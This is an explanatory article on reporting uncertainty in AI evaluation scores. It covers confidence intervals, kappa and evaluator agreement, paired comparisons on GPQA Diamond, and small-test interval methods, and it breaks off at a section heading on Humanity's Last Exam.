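# Reporting uncertainty in AI evaluation scores: confidence in the score and agreement between evaluators

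## Why agreement between evaluators is not confidence in the score

An AI evaluation tests an AI system and produces a numerical score, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or a grade out of a hundred for its medical advice. Developers use these scores to decide whether a model is ready for release, regulators use them to judge its risks, and customers use them to choose between products. Every score raises two separate concerns. It may differ from the quantity it is meant to measure, and the people or programs that graded the answers may have disagreed about the grades. Published evaluations often give a figure for only one of these concerns, and readers may mistake it for the other. For example, a report that graders agreed on 95% of the answers describes how consistent the graders were, but the score could still be ten points too high.

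### How an evaluation becomes a number

In an evaluation, an AI system answers a set of items, which are individual questions or tasks, and an evaluator grades each answer. The evaluator can be a person, an answer key, a software test that runs code the system has written, or a second language model, called an AI judge. Terms vary; Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls an item a task, an attempt at it a trial, and the evaluator a grader. It runs several trials per task because a model's output changes from run to run.

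A grade may be a pass or fail. For longer answers, evaluators often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calculates a grade by adding the points for the criteria an answer meets, subtracting penalties for listed faults, and dividing by the highest possible total. The system's score is the average grade over all items.

Reports are often vague about the target quantity, meaning what that average is supposed to estimate. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two candidates in a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. As Executive Gov, a news site, summarises them, "benchmark accuracy" concerns the fixed set of questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" concerns the broader population of similar questions. Most readers care about the broader population because they will use the model on questions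 that aren't in the test.

If the target is the broader population, the items are a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. It shrinks as the number of items grows. For a score of 70%, it is about 2.3 percentage points with 400 items and 0.7 with 4,000. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score. The 95% describes how often the method works. If someone repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh items and built an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the target quantity, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. One of those assumptions is that the grades are right on average, which the calculation does not check.

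Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. An evaluator who overrates confident prose will still do so after ten thousand answers. Measurement specialists therefore distinguish reliability, which is the consistency of grades across evaluators or repetitions, from validity, which is whether the score measures what it is claimed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), from education research, describes hypothetical observers who count pupils as engaged when they raise their hands. The observers would agree nearly every time, but they would all miss the pupil who is following quietly.

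An evaluator can be highly consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and recorded every change the agents made to the database. An AI judge then read the conversations. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a correct one, in only 56.2% of cases. The 56.2% figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because the benchmark's scoring also misses some things. Stronger evidence comes from 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the set-up,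 and did no better when Im gave it the policy document.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two evaluators gave the same grade. Its weakness is that people can agree without looking. Two evaluators who each pass 70% of the answers by drawing lots will both pass 49% of them and both fail 9%, so they will agree on 58% without having read a word. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that takes this part out:

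kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two evaluators' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the evaluators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

The correction makes kappa depend heavily on how common each grade is. If two evaluators agree on 93% of 400 answers and each passes half the answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.43 divided by 0.50, or 0.86. But if almost all the answers are good, each evaluator might pass 385 and fail 15, with only one failure in common. They still agree on 372 answers, or 93%, but two people who each passed 385 answers at random would agree on about 92.8%, so kappa is roughly 0.002 divided by 0.072, or 0.03.

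Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the two figures are consistent. The evaluators in the example agree about the good answers but not about the bad ones. Of the 29 answers that at least one evaluator failed, both failed only one. Readers need both figures, because the 93% alone hides this disagreement and the kappa of 0.03 alone suggests that the evaluators agreed on nothing.

Kappa can differ widely between studies with almost identical raw agreement. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges apply rubrics to AI-written research reports, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts and kappa was 0.53. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators gave the same mark for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was −0.11 because both annotators marked nearly everything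 4 or 5.

Kappa becomes useless when the correct answer is the same for every item. RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing AI judges, listed the better answer first in every pair. With such a key, a judge's observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order of the answers, and their 21 AI judges then reached kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

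Lopsided grades are common in safety testing, where in some batches almost no answer counts as a refusal, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark whose quality ratings bunch near the top of the scale, uses a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such data. That choice is defensible, but a coefficient that stays high when nearly every grade is the same cannot show that the evaluators would recognise a bad answer. It is better to print how many answers both evaluators passed, both failed, or only one passed, so that readers can work out any coefficient they like.

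Two measures related to kappa are common. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of evaluators, works when some grades are missing, and can count a small difference between grades as less disagreement than a large one. The intraclass correlation is used for marks on a numerical scale, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) explains it as the part of the variation in marks that comes from the answers and not from who marked them. Many authors use none of these measures. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 had no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers to cover known weak spots, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

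### One set of 400 answers, two pairs of evaluators

Suppose an AI system answers 400 questions and gets 240 (60%) right. Suppose its accuracy on the broader population of such questions, which is the target quantity, is also 60%. Nobody involved knows this figure. Two evaluators grade every answer pass or fail.

Suppose two evaluators grade the same 400 answers. Both pass every correct answer, but both also pass the same 40 wrong answers, which are fluent and confidently worded. They agree on all 400 grades, so kappa is 1. The score is 280 out of 400, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65.5% to 74.5%. The correct score is 240 out of 400, or 60%, which is outside that interval.

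Now a careless pair replaces them. Both evaluators can tell correct answers from wrong ones, but each independently ticks the wrong box one time in ten. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so expected agreement is 82%. Each passes nine tenths of the 240 correct answers and one tenth of the 160 wrong ones, for a total of 232 and a score of 58%. Chance agreement at that pass rate is 51.3%, and kappa is about 0.63.

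| | Charmed pair | Careless pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades per evaluator | 40 of 400 | about 40 of 400 |
| Agreement | 100% | 82% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.63 |
| Score | 70% | 58% |
| 95% confidence interval | 65.5% to 74.5% | 53.2% to 62.8% |
| Contains the true 60%? | no | yes |

All four evaluators make the same number of mistakes. The careless ones each fail about 24 correct answers and pass about 16 wrong ones, and most of these errors cancel in the average. The charmed ones err only by passing wrong answers, which raises the score by the full ten points. They also pass the same wrong answers, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the problem. If they had each passed 40 different wrong answers, the score would still have been 70%, but they would have disagreed on 80 answers and someone would probably have investigated. Adding more answers makes the problem worse, because the interval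 narrows around the wrong value. With 4,000 answers, the charmed pair's interval runs from 68.6% to 71.4%.

The example slightly understates how much careless grading can distort a score. Random slips pull any pass rate towards 50%. With one slip in ten, the expected score is 10% plus eight tenths of the true accuracy, which is two points too low when the true accuracy is 60% and eight points too low when it is 90%. At 90%, the same two evaluators would report 82%, with an interval from 78.2% to 85.8% that excludes the true value. Random errors in single grades can therefore bias the average. The evaluators' agreement would still be 82%, but kappa would fall from 0.63 to 0.39, even though neither evaluator had become less accurate.

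Real evaluators can be nearly as one-sided as the charmed pair. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short science answers, each containing a known subset of ten required points, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. On the 180 answers for which its output was usable, the model accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. An evaluator with these error rates would give the 400 answers in the example a score of about 64%. The interval, 59.4% to 68.8%, would barely include the true score. With 4,000 answers, the interval would narrow to 62.6% to 65.6% and exclude the true score.

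Zhu also computed KR-20, a standard statistic of internal consistency that appeals to practitioners because it requires no reference labels, the grades that a checker treats as correct. KR-20 was 0.52 both for the judge's verdicts and for a set of verdicts with no errors, so it did not reveal the judge's leniency.

An evaluator that gives the same verdict twice can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes showed their AI judges pairs of answers in both orders and asked which answer was better. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again (test-retest reliability of at least 0.95). Yet Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%, where an impartial judge would have chosen it 50% of the time. Repeating the question could not expose this preference, because the judges repeated it too, but swapping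 the order made them contradict themselves.

### What agreement does show

Low agreement is a useful warning that is easy to obtain. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes. These need different remedies, and the coefficient doesn't show which cause is present, so someone has to read the disputed answers. If two evaluators fail different answers and neither can later explain why, the disagreement is noise, and a second look or a third evaluator will help. If they interpreted the same criterion differently, the rubric needs rewriting.

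Sometimes evaluators disagree even though they understand the criterion. Thomas and colleagues mention a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher would call good support and another would call giving the answer away. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation over all criteria was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the answers. When one expert marked high, others systematically marked low, in line with different clinical approaches and different opinions on what an AI should attempt at all. More training would not settle such a dispute, and the average of the three ratings may represent a standard that none of the experts holds.

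Random disagreement also limits how closely one evaluator's grades can track the truth. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the correlation between one evaluator's grades and anything else, including the truth, cannot exceed the square root of the grades' reliability. For the careless pair, kappa can stand in for reliability because both evaluators pass the same share of answers. Their kappa is 0.63, so the limit is 0.79, which is also the actual correlation between either evaluator's grades and the correctness of the answers. For the charmed pair, kappa is 1, so the limit is 1, but the actual correlation is 0.80. The two pairs' grades track the truth about equally well despite their different kappas, so agreement doesn't show how close an evaluator comes to the limit.

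High agreement shows that other evaluators with the same training and instructions would probably have given much the same grades. The textbook formula turns this agreement into an error bar by multiplying the spread of scores between models by the square root of one minus the reliability. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example, the spread is 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, which gives 1.6 points, so two models about three points apart could change places on a rerun. This error bar covers only random error. Agreement can also be high for poor reasons. James notes that tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgements, which may raise their agreement.

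### Reading the interval and the agreement together

The width of a score's confidence interval depends mostly on the number of items, while agreement depends on the evaluators and their instructions, so an interval of any width can occur with any level of agreement.

A narrow interval and high agreement support the claim that the score is reproducible, meaning that a team using new items of the same kind and similar evaluators should get a similar score. They don't support the claim that the score is accurate, and the charmed pair with 4,000 answers is an example. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with reference labels from a better source, such as specialists with time to check the facts.

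When the interval is narrow and agreement is low, the average is stable but the individual grades are not. Readers can use the average, and they can often use the ranking of several systems if the noise affects all the systems equally. They should not rely on the grade of any particular answer, and they should expect real differences between systems to look smaller than they are. With the careless pair, systems with true accuracies of 60% and 90% would score 58% and 82%, so a gap of 30 points would appear as 24. If the evaluators disagree over a contested question, the narrow interval is for an average that mixes different standards, and the report should give the score under each standard separately.

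When evaluators agree closely but the interval is wide, the evaluation usually has too few items. Suppose two evaluators agree completely on 40 answers and pass 28 of them. The score is 70%, and the interval runs from about 56% to 84%. The grades may be good enough for discussing those 40 answers, if someone has ruled out a shared error, but they support only a rough estimate of how the system performs. Adding a third evaluator who agrees with the other two would not narrow the interval.

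When the interval is wide and agreement is low, the result supports almost no claims about the system, but it is still useful as a pilot. It makes sense to read the disputed answers and fix the rubric before adding more items, because a larger test with the same rubric would only give a more precise average of inconsistent grades.

How to divide a budget between items and evaluators is a question with a formula, which the Stanford AIMS Lab takes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. For comparisons between models, the variance of the random error is approximately

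A / (number of items) + B / (number of evaluators) + C / (items × evaluators)

Here A is how much a model's performance varies from item to item, B is how much evaluators differ in their treatment of particular models, and C is the remaining variation. The budget is best spent on items if A is the largest term and on evaluators if B is. An error that all the evaluators share appears in none of the three terms, so adding items or like-minded evaluators will not reduce it. For AI judges, the lab advises having people also grade some of the answers, which form the calibration set. The differences between the two sets of grades give an estimate of the judge's bias, to the extent that the people's grades are right.

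## A confidence interval for a multiple-choice benchmark

A confidence interval is simplest to calculate for a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, because a program can grade the answers by comparing letters. Two copies of that program will always agree, so perfect agreement between evaluators is uninformative here. The interval instead measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions and the model's variability.

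GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of this kind, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. The questions come from a larger set of 448 that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% of the full set right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

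GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026, 26 models score 90% or more, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls it "clearly saturated". It is still a good example because so many published comparisons depend on it.

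The calculations below use an invented model that gets 174 of the 198 questions right (87.9%) and an invented rival that gets 178 right (89.9%). Scores in this range are common among capable models that are not at the very top.

### From 174 correct answers to an interval

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model's accuracy on the broader population of similar questions is p, the score on one randomly drawn question has variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent questions has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that. Nobody knows p, so the observed score takes its place:

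standard error = √(0.879 × 0.121 / 198) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, with 95% of outcomes within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Here, 1.96 standard errors is 4.5 points, so the interval runs from about 83% to 92%.

The same formula gives the top score on the Vals AI leaderboard, 95.45%, an interval of 92.6% to 98.4%. Fourteen other models score within that range. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions of the same kind, or about 790 in total.

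### Questions as a sample

Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that applies the statistics of experiments to AI evaluation. Miller starts from the assumption used in the calculation above, that the questions are a random sample from a much larger population.

Miller splits the score on each question into two parts. One is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times, and the other is the luck of a single attempt. The variance of the overall score splits in the same way:

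variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

The variance between questions comes from some questions being harder for the model than others, since a different sample of questions would have contained a different mix. There is also variance within each question, because the model does not always give the same answer.

The formula also requires that the questions be independent, and in many tests they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller therefore calculates a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions about the same passage:

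clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum, over all such pairs, of (score on one − average) × (score on the other − average)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. When the scores within a passage are positively correlated, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When the scores are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the standard error stays about the same. If all the scores within a passage were identical, each passage would count as a single observation.

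The correction can be large. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test, was 0.44 points by the ordinary formula and 1.34 with clustering, about three times as large. DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

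GPQA Diamond has no shared passages, so the simple formula is a reasonable start. Questions by the same writer on the same narrow topic could still form mild clusters. An evaluator who knows who wrote each question can check by calculating the standard error with and without clustering.

### Asking each question more than once

If the model answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the results for each question, the variance within questions falls to 1/K of its original size. The variance between questions stays the same, so repeating the test can't reduce the total variance below that amount.

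The limit depends on how consistently the model answers each question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

A strong model on GPQA Diamond may be much more consistent than that. Suppose the invented model always gets 168 questions right, always gets 18 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 12, for an expected score of 174. Only about 14% of the total variance comes from random variation in its answers to the same question, so sixteen runs would reduce the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.2 percentage points.

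Sixteen runs of 198 questions yield 3,168 answers, but the sixteen answers to each question form a cluster, so the correct method is to average them first and then calculate the standard error across the 198 averages. Treating all the answers as separate questions would be a serious mistake. Putting 3,168 into the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points.

Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times on GPQA Diamond. Its standard errors are still about 2 to 3 points, as one would expect if most of the variance comes from differences between questions. The error bars on its main chart extend one standard error on either side of the score. A bar of that length contains the quantity being estimated in only about 68% of repetitions, and doubling the bar's length gives roughly a 95% interval.

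There are two other ways to reduce the luck within questions, and Miller recommends only one of them. If the model answers with a single letter and no prior reasoning, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score, which removes the luck entirely. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so evaluators can seldom use this method.

The other way is to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting. At temperature zero, a model that used to get a two-option question right 60% of the time will always get it right, and a model that got it right 40% of the time will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions, this triples the variance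 between questions, which repeats cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances of a correct answer range evenly from one third to one, the average rises from 67% to 75% even though the underlying model is the same.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

The hypothetical second model answered 178 questions correctly, four more than the first. Its interval runs from about 86% to 94%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's interval of 83% to 92%. But overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ, because both answered the same questions. If the sample happened to include many hard questions, both scores would be lower.

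| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 168 | 6 |
| **First model wrong** | 10 | 14 |

The models got different results on only 16 questions, of which the rival won 10 and the first model 6. The other 182 questions do not favour either model. To use this information, give each question a difference of +1 if only the rival was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 4/198, or 2.0 points. Its standard error comes from the spread of the differences:

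paired standard error = √((16/198 − 0.0202²) / 198) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points

The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 2 points plus or minus 4, or about −2 to +6. Someone with only the two totals would have to combine the separate standard errors, which gives √(2.32² + 2.14²) ≈ 3.2 points and an interval of plus or minus 6. Pairing narrows the interval by more than a third without requiring new questions.

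Even so, the paired interval includes zero. A simple check gives the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 questions they disagreed on would be like a coin toss, and 16 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. The rival would have needed to win at least 13 of the 16 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the models tend to miss the same questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores here is about 0.6. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. With the correlation, a reader can calculate the paired standard error from the two separate standard errors. Few leaderboards publish the correlation, and readers who see only two percentages have to use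 the wider, unpaired interval.

Miller also shows how a table of scores can mislead, using two fictional models and three tests. The first model leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. It trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 points on MGSM. The interval for the MATH difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for the other two differences include zero. The only difference distinguishable from zero therefore favours the first model, although the second scores higher on two of the three tests.

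### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can find out before running a test whether it could detect a difference of interest. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of the test, and they often aim for 80%. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Miller's formula for paired comparisons is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired differences) / (smallest difference of interest)²

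The variance here is for a single question. Miller's main example uses 1/9, so detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is a slip, because the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives a variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The practical advice hardly changes, because many specialised tests have far fewer questions than either number.

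The difference between the two invented models' scores varies less from question to question than it does for Miller's models, with a variance of about 0.08. Reliably detecting a real gap of 2 points between them would still take about 1,550 questions. With 198 questions, the gap would have to be about 5.6 points to be detected reliably. The first fifteen models on the Vals AI leaderboard are all within 3 points of each other.

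Collecting several answers per question can help, especially when a model's results vary a lot between attempts. In Miller's example of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The same slip affects these figures, which would be 12.9 and 6.8 with the stated correlation.

### Accuracy on these questions and accuracy on similar ones

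So far the target has been accuracy on the broader population of questions. Some readers have a narrower question, such as whether a developer's published score can be reproduced when someone else runs the same 198 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) treats the two targets separately, calling accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the broader population "generalized accuracy".

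The score is the best simple estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. When the 198 questions are themselves the target, it no longer matters that another draw would have contained other questions. Only the luck within each question remains. The invented model with 168 certain successes, 18 certain failures and 12 toss-ups shows how much this matters:

| Half-width of the 95% interval | One run | Sixteen runs |
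|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 198 questions | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |

NIST notes that the usual formula is valid for accuracy on similar questions but gives too wide an interval for accuracy on the benchmark itself. An evaluator needs repeated runs to calculate the narrower interval, because a single run does not show which questions the model would answer correctly only some of the time. Extra runs can determine accuracy on the benchmark almost exactly, but they do little to improve the estimate of accuracy on similar questions.

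Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions. If each invented model repeated its own answers on every run, the rival would certainly be four questions better on GPQA Diamond, but its estimated lead on similar questions would still be 2 points plus or minus 4.

The distinction matters when an outsider checks a developer's claim. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its results and judged the differences against its standard errors of 2 to 3 points. Both sides used the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain a discrepancy. The smaller uncertainty from repeated runs would be a stricter standard, and a test that uses the larger standard errors will miss some real discrepancies.

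Keller and colleagues also propose a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its standard form, such a model describes the chance of a correct answer through two unknowns, the ability of the AI system and the difficulty of the question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many systems. Keller and colleagues did this for 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests. On GPQA Diamond, the estimates of accuracy on similar questions were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals.

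The method also provides information that an average score cannot. NIST reports that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. An unusually high difficulty estimate can also point to a faulty question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, some of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, their results on the table task varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to the next. More runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the argument task, while more questions would reduce it more on the table task.

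The extra precision requires extra assumptions. The standard form assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that repeated answers are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. The simplest version also assumes that a question that is hard for one system is equally hard for the others, relative to their ability. A group of questions that no system can get right would not fit the bell curve, nor would questions that some models had seen in training. NIST says that the intervals are more efficient when the model is "well specified" and that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. One run of a single system provides too little information to fit such a model well, so the simple formula is the better choice in that case.

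### When the test has only a few dozen questions

As models have become too capable for GPQA Diamond, evaluators have turned to harder tasks that cost more to write and run. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests. Five of the nine tests in its current index have 100 tasks or fewer, and one has only 40. The usual formula becomes unreliable for tests this small.

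Suppose a model gets all 30 questions right on a small test. The formula gives √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 30 questions about 21% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% about 4% of the time. The formula fails because it estimates the spread from the observed score, and that estimate is zero when every answer is right.

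An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this problem. For each possible true accuracy, it takes the standard error that would apply if that accuracy were the real one. It then keeps every accuracy for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end has a simple form:

lower end = n / (n + 1.96²) = 30 / 33.84 ≈ 0.887

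The interval runs from about 89% to 100%. For 174 correct out of 198, Wilson's method gives 82.6% to 91.7%, with each end less than a point from the usual result. The choice of method matters little with that many questions, at least for scores not close to 100%.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Wilson's interval came close to its stated level even on those.

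A Bayesian interval did too. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely and updates it with the results. For 30 correct out of 30, it runs from about 88.8% to 99.9%. If the starting assumption is right, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this particular interval. Many people wrongly read an ordinary confidence interval this way.

Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute Miller's formulas for tests with thousands of questions, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough. They also argue that the alternatives work just as well on large tests, so evaluators lose nothing by always using them. They found that Miller's clustered standard errors failed on small tests. Of the methods they tried for clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached the right coverage across test sizes.

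### Eight prompts and twenty support tickets

Developers are most tempted to use small tests when they have to choose quickly among several options. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) examines such a choice with real data. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small language model, gemma3:1b, to sort customer-support tickets into categories. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The model processed 120 tickets with each prompt, and Arawjo treated the results on all 120 as the truth. Arawjo then drew 20 tickets at random, 5,000 times, to see what a developer with only 20 tickets would have concluded.

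A developer who picked the prompt with the highest score would have chosen a worse prompt 43% of the time. Checking whether error bars of one standard error overlapped would hardly have helped, because they were separate in only 0.1% of cases.

Many analysts would use the bootstrap here. It draws 20 tickets with replacement from the original 20, recalculates the difference between the two prompts, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. These intervals contained the true difference in only 88% of draws, and a more refined version that adjusts for skewed data contained it in 82%. The reason is similar to the problem with the perfect score. If the two prompts give the same results on all 20 tickets, every resample also shows no difference, and the interval has no width.

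Eight prompts also make 28 pairs, and the chance that at least one of the 28 intervals misses the true difference is much higher than 5%. A standard correction widens each interval so that all 28 should be right together 95% of the time. Even after this correction, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws.

Arawjo recommends Douglas Bonett and Robert Price's interval for paired pass-or-fail results. Their method adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before calculating the standard error, so the interval's width is never zero. With this method and the same correction, at least one of the 28 intervals missed in only 0.6% of draws. For the two invented models on GPQA Diamond, the method changes the split from 10 to 6 into 11 to 7 and again gives a gap of about 2 points plus or minus 4.

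Because the method is this cautious, it needs more data to rule prompts out. With 20 tickets, it ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, it did so in 97%, and it usually eliminated about two others. Arawjo regards the weak result at 20 tickets as the correct reading of the data, and the 43% figure supports that view. A developer with only 20 tickets could pick any of the better prompts for now, but should not claim to have found the best one.

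In wider simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also favours Wilson's interval for a single pass rate and warns against the bootstrap. On paired pass-or-fail data, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Both teams agree that the usual formula and the ordinary bootstrap understate the uncertainty on small tests.

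### What the interval takes for granted

All these methods assume the questions are a random sample from the population the reader cares about. GPQA Diamond was filtered to keep only questions that experts could answer and most non-experts could not. The interval of 83% to 92% therefore applies, at best, to other questions that would pass the same filter, not to graduate-level science in general, let alone to the work of a scientist.

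The calculation also assumes that the model did not see the questions during training. Epoch AI warns that leaked questions can inflate benchmark results. A leak raises the score on the 198 questions without raising accuracy on new ones, so the interval moves up too. If the model has memorised some of the answers, the interval may also narrow, because scores near 100% have smaller standard errors.

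The interval also doesn't account for differences in how evaluators run the test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over sixteen runs, with a standard error of about 3 points, and attributes the gap to different evaluation settings.

The calculation's most important assumption is that every answer was graded correctly. A program counted the 174 correct answers by matching responses to a key, and a match can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of science. Epoch AI's program gives credit only if the answer appears in a prescribed format. Under this rule, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over sixteen runs, ten percentage points below the score expected from guessing.

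An error in the key has the same effect, because the program marks every correct answer to that question as wrong. Ten wrong grades in one direction would shift a score on GPQA Diamond by 5 points, more than the half-width of the interval for 174 correct answers. A model that scores 96.3% misses only about seven of the 198 questions, so a handful of errors in the key could account for most of the gap between its score and 100%.

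## Two benchmarks whose checked answer keys were wrong

Experts checked the answers to GPQA Diamond before its release, and the developers of other benchmarks have taken similar care, but such checks can miss errors. Later reviewers found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions graded against an answer key, and in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by software tests. Repeating either kind of grading gives almost the same verdicts, so no measure of agreement would have exposed the faults.

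### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

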